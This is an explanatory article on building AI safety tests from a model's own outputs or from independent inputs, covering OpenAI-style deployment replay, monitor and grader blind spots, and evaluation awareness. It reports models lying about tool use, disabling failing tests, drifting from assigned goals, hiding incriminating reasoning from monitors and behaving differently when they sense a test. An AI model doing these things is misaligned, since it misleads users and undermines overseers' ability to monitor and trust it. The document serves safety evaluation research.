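# Drawing AI safety tests from a model's own outputs or from independent inputs

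## Where safety-test inputs come from

A safety test puts an AI model in a situation and records what the model does. In an own-distribution test, testers take the situation from the model's own behaviour, for instance by letting the model do ordinary work and reading the logs. In an independent test, they take it from a source that does not depend on the model, such as a person trying to provoke a bad answer, a program that searches for one, or a different AI system.

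Before releasing a model, developers test it using both its own outputs and independent inputs. Letting the model run shows how often it fails in the situations it normally gets into, but gives hardly any evidence about other situations. A hostile prompt can reveal a failure that would never appear in a million ordinary conversations, but finding it once does not show how often it will happen. Many real tests combine material from the model with material from elsewhere, so it helps to identify where each part came from before asking what the test can measure.

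A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to finish programming jobs. Suppose that in 1 run out of 200 it breaks the build, meaning that the project's code no longer compiles. In 1 out of 50 of those runs, it deletes user data while trying to fix the build, and it never deletes data otherwise. The agent therefore deletes data in 1/200 × 1/50 of all runs, or 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 runs, testers should expect about 50 broken builds and one deletion.

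The same agent has another fault that will not appear in any of those runs. When it takes over a half-finished job from an agent that has been disabling failing tests, it keeps disabling them, though it never does this in jobs it starts itself.

### The probability of a run

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, already has the vocabulary for this. In OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening part of an introduction to the field, a policy is the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. For a trained model, the rule gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, and a rollout, or trajectory, is one whole run: the states the agent met and what it did in each. The probability of a rollout is a product:

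P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here τ is the rollout, π is the policy and ρ₀(s₀) is the probability of the starting state. At each step t, the product ∏ multiplies in the policy's probability of the action aₜ and the environment's probability of the next state.

Suppose the coding agent breaks builds only by upgrading outdated software libraries. One job in 10 involves such a library (a fact about starting states). The agent upgrades the library in 1 of every 10 of those jobs (a fact about its policy), and the upgrade breaks the build half the time (a fact about the environment). The agent therefore breaks the build in 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/2 of its jobs, or 1 in 200.

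A step in a language model's run can be defined in more than one way. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, takes the state to be the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action to be the next token (a word or piece of a word). Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, work with whole turns, so a run is a task prompt followed by model outputs alternating with feedback from the environment. Both descriptions give a run the same probability, because the probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

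Ren and colleagues also point out that the model's parameters affect only the policy, not the mix of tasks or the workings of the environment. But the histories a model faces at its tenth turn depend on the policy, because they contain its nine previous outputs. Nie makes the same observation about training, where changing the policy changes which states the model will visit next.

A tester can change any of these factors. If the coding agent gets only jobs with outdated libraries, broken builds rise to 1 in 20, although the agent is the same. If it runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the real system, where upgrades happen to succeed every time, the rate drops to zero. Both rates are wrong as measures of the agent, but the zero is more dangerous because nothing in the logs would suggest a problem.

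Testers often have to replace the environment, because an unreleased agent running on live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. For this reason, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used another language model to simulate the responses to an agent's tool calls. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, instead trained a simulator of the environment on logged runs.

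Testers can also replace the policy itself, for the opening steps or for the whole run. If two policies act in the same environment, the ratio of a run's probabilities under them depends only on the action probabilities, because the starting-state and environment terms are identical and cancel, as Liu and colleagues note. Testers can therefore compute the ratio even for an environment like the web, whose probabilities nobody can write down. Importance sampling uses this ratio to correct for having sampled from a policy other than the one being tested. But the ratios multiply across steps. If one policy gives each of ten actions twice the probability that the other does, it gives the whole run 1,024 times the probability.

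### What the model supplies to its own test

For language models, it is more useful to sort the parts of a test by who wrote them. A model can supply the responses that testers judge, the history it is responding to, and the opening prompt. A test can take one of these from the model and the others from somewhere else.

Many evaluations test a model on candidate answers from a fixed dataset instead of its own responses. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) compares this practice with letting the model answer the same prompts freely. Razeghi proves that the average harm from the two sources of answers differs by at most 2 × L × TV, where L is the largest harm score any answer can get and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any set of outcomes.

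That bound is too loose to rule out or detect rare failures. If each answer is scored 0 or 1 and TV is only 0.05, the formula allows a gap of 10 percentage points between the two harm rates. The true limit for such scores is half that, because a harm rate is then the probability of a set of outcomes. But even 5 points is far more than the 0.01% of runs in which the coding agent deletes data.

The tester also chooses where the history ends and the response begins. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried three places, replacing a complete earlier turn, part of the model's private reasoning, or roughly the first 25 words of the answer, cut off mid-sentence for the model to finish. The part the tester holds fixed is the prefix, and everything the model adds after it is the response.

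Five common kinds of test fit on this scheme as follows.

| Kind of test | Opening prompt | History | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling of one prompt | Tester | None, or fixed | Tested model, many times |
| Replay of real conversations | Users | Users and an earlier model | Tested model |
| Model-written prompts | Tested model or another model | Usually none | Tested model |
| Human or adversarial prompts | People or a search program | None, or built up during the attack | Tested model |
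| Start midway through another agent's task | Whoever set the task | The other agent and the environment | Tested model |

Repeated sampling keeps the input fixed and explores only the model's own responses, of which one answer per prompt is a small sample. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most probable answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% got at least one. The second figure may be too high, because an automatic judge scored the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests as getting a harmful reply, even if every answer were harmless.

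Model-written prompts can be either a tested model's own outputs or independent inputs, depending on which model wrote them. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 write 3,000 harmless either-or questions (tea or coffee, mountains or beaches) and gave a filtered set to other models, including Claude Opus 4.5. For those models, the questions were independent inputs. If a model answers questions it wrote itself, whatever it fails to think of goes untested.

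Human and adversarial prompts are the clearest case of independent inputs when the test is a single message, but they become less independent over a longer exchange. Wang and colleagues mention this about Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one model probes another. The auditor adapts its prompts to the tested model's earlier messages, so by the fifth turn both models have shaped the conversation history.

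### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Knowing who wrote a history does not settle whether the tested model would have got there by itself. For that, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer three definitions. They depend on a small positive probability threshold, α:

- A state is on-policy if the agent, following its own policy from a normal starting point, encounters it with probability greater than α.
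- A state is off-policy if some policy would encounter it with probability greater than α, but the agent's own policy does not.
- A state is unreachable if it is a valid state and no policy encounters it with probability greater than α.

"Valid" has a definite meaning here. It covers only states for which the rules of the environment determine what happens next. Witty and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent starts from a fixed square and has to move right at every step. It can never get to the upper left corner. But the corner is a perfectly good square, and an agent placed there could still walk to the goal. A screen of random pixels is not a state of any game, and failing on it would prove nothing. (Their main experiments use the Atari game Amidar.)

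To produce off-policy states, the paper suggests having the agent take some random actions, starting it from a position that a human player reached, or starting it midway through another agent's run, which the paper calls an agent swap. The paper warns in a footnote that the substitute policy may not really differ from the agent's own. For example, two coding agents trained on similar data may well leave a project in a similar state, and swapping one for the other would then test very little.

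The choice of threshold α can change whether a state counts as on-policy. The coding agent breaks the build in 0.5% of runs, so the broken build is on-policy if α is 0.1% and off-policy if α is 1%. An off-policy state can therefore be one that the agent caused entirely by itself. A state can also be possible but count as unreachable. For example, a disk fault that occurs in one run in a million, whatever the agent does, falls below any α a tester is likely to pick.

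Any particular 500-word conversation has a tiny probability, even under the model that produced it, so if every exact text were its own state, almost nothing would be on-policy. Testers therefore have to group texts into classes, such as "the build is broken" or "the user has asked twice and the model has refused twice", and apply the threshold to each class. The definitions do not specify how to group texts, so testers have to use their judgement.

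The definitions also depend on which starting states are normal for the model. If the coding agent always begins with a fresh task, then a project full of switched-off tests is off-policy for it. If its owners routinely hand it other agents' unfinished work, such projects are among its normal starting states, and inheriting switched-off tests is an ordinary deployment risk.

### Conversations that an earlier model began

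Replayed real conversations are hard to classify with these labels. Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and one version of ChatGPT, kept everything up to a given user message, and had the next version write the reply. The new model therefore answers a history containing its predecessor's words, so it is unclear whether it is in an on-policy state.

Whether a conversation recorded with an old model is on-policy for a new one depends on the conversation. The user's first message is a normal starting point for either model. After that, each of the old model's replies may or may not be one the new model would have written with reasonable probability, and the user's later messages react to those replies. The history is off-policy if the old model agreed to something the new one nearly always refuses, but if both would have given the same recipe, it is on-policy except for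 the wording. Williams and colleagues call all such histories "off-policy prefixes", which is accurate in that another model wrote the replies, but Witty's definitions require a finer distinction.

The researchers measured how much the source of the conversation prefixes matters by having GPT-5.4 continue some conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun and others that GPT-5.4 had begun. The model and test environment were the same, so any difference in misbehaviour had to come from the prefixes. In the worst-affected category, the two rates differed by a factor of about 2.5. That difference seems tolerable for a forecast, at least between closely related models, but the researchers warn against assuming that it would be as small for a model with substantially new abilities.

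Authorship might matter in a subtler way if a model treats its own words differently from similar words by another author, and there is decent evidence that models do. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models each read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the other four. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few next words. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. The effect was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and clear in those with about 70 billion. The five models came from different companies, so the difference would probably be smaller between a model's own text and its direct predecessor's.

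Models can also sometimes tell when asked that they didn't write a piece of text. Wang and colleagues inserted text that went against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences, then asked whether the words were its own. It flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the method, and none of the untouched text. Models almost never mentioned the insertions without being asked, but they often changed course without saying so. After inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 drifted back from the planted preference in 48.6% of cases. Wang and colleagues concede that it may have returned to a strong preference without recognising the insertion. Either way, a conversation history that a model didn't write can change its behaviour without leaving any sign in the transcript for a tester to notice.

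That shift is an error in the test if the history stands in for the model's own past. For the coding agent that takes over a stranger's project, the history really is someone else's, so the shift is part of what the test should measure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using a simulated stock-trading job. The models were instructed to maximise profit, while messages in the simulation pressed them to favour low-emission companies. Working alone for 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal almost perfectly. The researchers then had the other models take over from GPT-4o-mini after 30 steps in which it had strayed from the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had kept to the goal when working alone, mostly strayed further. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

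All the takeovers in that experiment began from one GPT-4o-mini run. In a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, the effect of an inherited history looked quite different. So some current models do have this fault, but how often it appears in practice would depend on which agents they inherit from and what those agents left behind.

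## Forecasting deployment from the model's own replies to real conversations

To predict how often a new model will fail after release, a developer needs the model's own replies and the right mix of situations. Razeghi defines the risk of a deployed model as an average over both: the prompts people send and the replies the model gives. With a whole conversation history in place of the prompt, the average is

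r(X) = Σₕ D(h | X) × Σᵧ π(y | h) × f(h, y)

Here X is the new model and h is a conversation up to some user message. D(h | X) is how often that conversation comes up when X is deployed, and π(y | h) is the probability that X gives the reply y. The last term, f, is 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is hard, because the user is pushing for something forbidden, and the model fails in 10% of those. It fails in 1 in 10,000 of the rest. Its overall rate is about 20 failures per 100,000 conversations, and half of them happen in ordinary conversations. A test made only of hard prompts would give a rate of 10%, which is 500 times too high. If the next model fails half as often on hard prompts but three times as often on ordinary ones, the test would show an improvement even though the overall rate rises from 20 to 35 per 100,000.

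Nobody knows D(h | X) before X is released, so deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published in June 2026, uses conversations with the previous model instead. It also replaces the live product with a test environment and f with an automated grader's verdict. The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely these three substitutes match what they replace, and OpenAI has measured the error from the first two fairly directly.

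A more basic objection is that an average is the wrong thing to measure when a single failure could be a disaster. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the method's lower limit as about 1 failure in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service handling 100 million messages a day would have about 500 failures a day. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues recommend adversarial testing, or oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling.

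### How the replay works

The researchers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, and the candidate model answers each one given the earlier conversation. Graders then label only the new reply. Each grader is GPT-5 Thinking with written instructions for one kind of failure. A separate automated audit searches the replies for kinds of failure that no grader covers yet.

The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast rate of the failure it checks for. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

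The study used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out private reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The graders covered 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

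The GPT-5.4 forecast is the most careful test of the method. The team registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation after the release and registered new predictions on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day, so the new predictions were blind to the results, even though they were made after the release. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

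### How good the forecasts were

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it correctly predicts that a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The set covers nine of the content categories, which gives 27 cases over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

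Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were ties, all for extremism, where the two models being compared had the same score and the test therefore predicted no direction. Without the ties, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, including those where the rate barely moved, replay was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. Replay was better, but by a smaller margin on these counts than 92% against 54% suggests.

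Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. Any method that puts the failures in roughly the right order will score well on this measure, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others whichever model is running. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecast and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

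Reusing the old rates turned out to be hard to beat. The team had predicted that replay would do better on average, using a score that penalises a forecast for making the observed number of failures improbable. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
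|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Most of replay's shortfall came from fabricated facts and calculator hacking. In both cases, replay forecast a large drop in the rate, but the rate rose.

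Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better in categories whose rates changed more. It came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This split favours replay, because a category counts as changed only if the old rate was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer also can't tell in advance which categories will change that much.

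Still, a baseline that always predicts "same as before" can never predict a change, whereas replay correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple.

Replay also predicted rates more accurately than the challenging prompts in 6 of the 9 categories they share (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the results. The baseline was also fairly weak, because they converted its test scores into predicted rates by fitting a line with two free parameters to just three earlier models.

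### Whether old conversations resemble new ones

Using an earlier model's conversations caused a fairly small error. GPT-5.4's rates when replaying GPT-5.2's conversations differed from its rates when replaying its own by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The replay of its own conversations also shows the error from the test environment. The model and the conversations are the same as in real use, so any gap between that replay and GPT-5.4's real rates must come from the environment or from chance. The two errors can point in opposite directions, so an accurate forecast may contain two large errors that cancel.

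The environment was the bigger problem, and the largest total error was a factor of 21.

Some of the error that the conversations introduced may come from using ones that were too old. Failure rates drift while a model is in service, as users and system prompts change. For the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. The team sampled from a long window to get broad coverage, but now thinks the most recent weeks might have worked better.

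The sample also leaves out a lot of what OpenAI's models do: business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, traffic from outside software that calls the models directly, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. A forecast that is accurate for the sampled conversations can still be wrong for these excluded uses.

A big jump in abilities would be harder to deal with. If a new model can suddenly run a company's accounts, people will ask it to, but last month's conversations contain no such requests.

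### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors have no access to ChatGPT's logs. The closest public substitute is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Replaying them shows how badly the method does when the conversations are two or three years old.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting estimates of failure rates in deployment were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in a given category, which is better than chance but probably not accurate enough to base a release decision on.

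*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models and 19 categories. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. In the six categories most closely tied to agent work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains little that resembles agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

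Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 of its prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything that seemed misaligned. Eleven of those models also had published scores from the auditing tool Petri, which uses invented scenarios. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

This result is strange because Petri's scenarios target serious misconduct, such as deception and undermining oversight, while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Perhaps models that behave well in ordinary conversations also behave well when the stakes are high. Or perhaps Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as giving in to users too easily or getting facts wrong. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, but the second should worry anyone who uses that score to measure serious risk.

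They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. Switching the judge to o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the check doesn't rule out this bias.

### The test environment and calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model opens its web browsing tool, uses it to do arithmetic, and behaves as though it had searched for something. This behaviour is both the method's best success and its worst failure. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, the audit detected it, so the method would have caught it before release. However, this is only one success, since they know of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during those months, and the case was fairly easy because the behaviour was fairly common.

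For GPT-5.4, the forecast for the same failure was too low by a factor of 21, at 1.7 per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. Someone relying on the forecast would have concluded that the problem was nearly gone, when it had tripled. Most of the error came from the environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed.

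The fix seems to have helped. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next generation, describes a test in which GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations and the results were compared with the real rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment, though several of the misalignment errors were too large to be chance. To forecast changes, OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, with a simulation of GPT-5.5. This works only if the environment distorts both models' behaviour equally. If it halves both rates, for example, the ratio between them is still right.

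The new release also gave OpenAI a chance to score the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, but the simulation had changed too much in between for the scoring to be fair. This is a weakness, because the method's main attraction is that its forecasts can be checked against what happened. In practice, only OpenAI can check forecasts about ChatGPT, since nobody else has the conversations.

Agents make the environment much harder to copy, because the files, programs and services they use may have changed since the original run. Williams and colleagues tested their tool simulator on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own staff. They gave the simulator four aids:

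- the original run, so that an identical command could get an identical answer
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

The original run also helps reproduce outages and other tool failures, which matters because unexpected failures often lead agents to misbehave. It helps less if the new model approaches the task differently.

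To measure realism, the team showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In OpenAI's later tests, the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 42%. The judge in that test was also a newer model, so the drop could reflect less convincing simulations or a better judge.

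Failure rates in simulation and real use may differ even if a judge can't tell the two apart. OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol provides more direct evidence. The simulation predicted that the model would more often than GPT-5.5 take seriously misaligned actions, meaning ones that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real work. This forecast was probably easier than usual because some of the replayed runs came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

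### Evaluation awareness

A test environment can also give misleading results if the model recognizes it as a test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may lead the model to behave better, or just differently, than it would with real users. OpenAI says this has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Evaluation awareness can also grow during training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described one training run in which it rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of the model.

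Real conversations should give a model fewer hints that it is being tested than invented ones do. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript was a test. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that this was an alignment test and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

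| Measure | Real conversations | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The first row overstates the problem with conventional tests, because the separate copy relied mostly on obvious format clues that the tested model may not use, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The 5% of real conversations that it classified as tests were mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with homework. But the other two rows are based on the tested model's own reasoning, and they also show large gaps.

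GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations in this comparison, so it had no earlier replies by a different model to notice. A real forecast always contains such replies, and Wang and colleagues found that models can react to planted text without mentioning it. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring because one of its 20 categories was reasoning that mentions being in an evaluation, which occurred at a rate of 2.7 per 100,000 when GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations and 2.2 per 100,000 in real use.

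For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding-agent tasks with two models. GPT-6 Astra got 34 flags for seriously misaligned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 73. This difference may overstate the improvement, because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

OpenAI puts more weight on its realism test, in which a judge took Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. It argues that the 0.76% isn't a proper baseline for Astra because the original traffic came from a mix of models. That's fair, and Astra might be just as suspicious in real work as in the simulation. But the realism test shows only whether another model can spot the simulation, not whether Astra did, which is what matters here.

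A better check was to drop every task on which either model showed signs of awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness that the models put into words doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness they kept out of their reasoning still could. Evaluation awareness was much more common in the invented scenarios. Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples in its own tests, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

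Another approach is to keep the invented scenarios and make them more convincing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares ordinary Petri audits with more realistic versions, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Testers don't need private logs for these scenarios and can aim them at situations that ordinary users rarely create, but they can't use them to estimate how often those situations come up.

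### What the graders miss

Checking a forecast against real conversations can't reveal a bad grader, because the same grader produces both the predicted and the measured failure rates. If the grader misses half of all failures, it might find 10 per 100,000 in the simulation and 10 per 100,000 after release. The forecast would then look perfect even though the true rate is 20 per 100,000.

False alarms also inflate the estimated rates, especially for rare failures. A grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000 adds 10 per 100,000 to the rate, which is more than the whole measured rate for self-harm in GPT-5.4 (3.7 per 100,000). False alarms may explain one result in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The simulation suggested an increase in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations was making true statements look invented.

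OpenAI has measured how well one of its graders, the monitor it uses for coding agents, catches failures. The monitor caught 97.6% of 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as seriously misaligned. It rated 69% of 63 borderline transcripts as serious. Somebody had to notice these failures before they could be included, so neither figure covers failures that everybody overlooked.

OpenAI imitated an unfamiliar kind of failure by removing the description of each category from the monitor's instructions and running the monitor again. It still gave 95% of the serious cases at least a moderate rating, but it rated fewer than half as serious. At the time, staff mainly reviewed transcripts rated serious, so they would probably have missed many failures of a new kind.

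Many of the graders also depend on the chain of thought. A reply that states a guess as a fact looks the same whether the model was dishonest or mistaken, and often only the reasoning shows which. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories grew only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

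This dependence is becoming a bigger problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. Serious flags fell from 73 to 34, and some of that fall could be because the monitor had less evidence to detect, not because Astra misbehaved less. This probably doesn't explain most of the fall, since Astra also did much better in tests that score actions, such as whether it attacks a computer system outside its assignment. But the replay can't show how much of the fall is due to each cause.

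### One reply at a time

In a replay, the new model writes one reply and the simulation stops, so the new model never sees a response to its reply or has to continue the conversation from there. The next replay starts from a conversation in which the old model wrote every earlier answer.

Suppose a new model makes up a test result in 1% of its replies, the old model did so in 0.1%, and the new model defends a made-up result half the time when the previous reply contains one. A replay gives the correct rate of made-up results for the new model, 1%. But it shows the new model defending them in only 0.05% of replies, because the previous replies came from the old model, which rarely made up results. In real use, the previous replies would come from the new model, and the figure would be about 0.5%, ten times as high.

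Users also react to what a model writes. If the new model is more flattering, people may tell it more about themselves or ask for bolder advice, so its tenth reply may come in a conversation that the old model would not have had. Razeghi makes a similar point about dialogue in general, that how a model settles a conflict in one reply limits its options in the next.

Some evidence suggests that this was a modest problem for ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates, though they describe these experiments as preliminary and give no numbers. Their comparison of GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.2's is stronger evidence. GPT-5.4's conversations contained its earlier replies and its users' reactions to them, so the worst-case factor of 2.5 includes this effect, along with any change in what users asked for. But the researchers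 could make this comparison only after release, and only for two closely related models.

Testers can also write a history of misbehavior themselves and see whether the model corrects it. Wang and colleagues built such a test from 500 transcripts in which an agent is already misbehaving, and checked whether the model that takes over flags the earlier actions. This measures how a model responds to earlier misbehavior, but not how often the model would produce such a history itself.

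A coding agent can make many tool calls in a single turn, so a replay shows how the new model handles the results of its own recent actions. If it deletes the wrong file early in the turn, the simulator can return the resulting errors, and the grader can assess how the model responds. But the model still starts with the files the earlier model left, including any notes or half-finished changes.

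## Situations the model creates for itself

A self-induced state is a situation that arises because of the model's own earlier outputs. If the coding agent breaks a build and then has to repair it, the broken build is a self-induced state. Models get into such states in at least three ways:

- Their errors accumulate. The agent gives a function the wrong name at step 5 and spends the rest of the job writing code that depends on it.
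- They change their environment or their users, and then have to deal with the result. A chatbot that answers medical questions confidently will probably get more of them.
- They drift during a long exchange. Each reply differs only slightly in tone or topic from the last, but after 50 turns the conversation is somewhere no user would have started it.

Testers who write prompts independently seldom produce these states, because writing a realistic one requires knowing which mistakes the model makes and how it reacts to them. Some of these states are also so odd that few testers would think of them, such as a prompt that consists of the same command twenty times. *DeLoop* (2026) deals with agents that get stuck repeating themselves. In 69.8% of the tasks in one collection, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, proposed a tool call it had already made. The figure was 71.3% when a filter refused the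 repeated calls and returned the earlier results.

An independent prompt can still lead to a self-induced state if the model gets enough turns. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026) describes what happens when a user repeatedly sends only the word "hi". The first seven or so replies were mostly confused. The model then started some form of entertainment, often a serial story, and developed it over 50 to 100 turns before its replies shrank to single emoji. Because the user's messages never changed, the difference between turn 1 and turn 60 must have come from the model's own replies.

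### What a first mistake can cost

The classic analysis of accumulating errors comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that has studied recordings of an expert, such as someone driving a car in a racing game. In the situations the expert encountered, the learner picks a different action with probability e. The question is how much worse than the expert the learner does when it drives alone for T steps, if each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1.

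Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, it is in the same states the expert would have been in, so its error rate on the recordings applies. Call that rate eₜ at step t, with an average of e over the run. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is then at most eₜ. After that, the car may be in a ditch that the expert never drove into, and the recordings give no information about what the learner will do. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at that step and every later one, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

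extra cost ≤ Σₜ eₜ × (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σₜ eₜ = T² × e

For e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 mistakes, which has no effect because a run has only 100 steps. But a learner that has a 1% chance of a first mistake at every step and never recovers still makes about 37 mistakes per run on average. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example, in which a program predicts a sequence and each output depends on the one before. The formula they give for it yields about 29 mistakes.

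The bound's quadratic growth is easier to see in short runs. A learner that never recovers averages 0.53 mistakes in 10 steps and 1.97 in 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes.

Now suppose that e is the learner's error rate in the states it gets into by itself. Imagine that the expert takes over the wheel partway through, and compare two runs in which the learner hands over one step apart. The extra step makes a difference only if the learner disagrees with the expert there, which has probability eₜ. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run, given that the expert drives from then on. Keeping the learner in control for one more step therefore costs at most u × eₜ, and doing this for all T steps gives

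extra cost ≤ u × T × e

With u = 1, that is 1 mistake in 100 steps.

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to get a low error rate in these states. In each round, the learner drives, the expert labels every visited state with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the labels collected so far. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to u × T.

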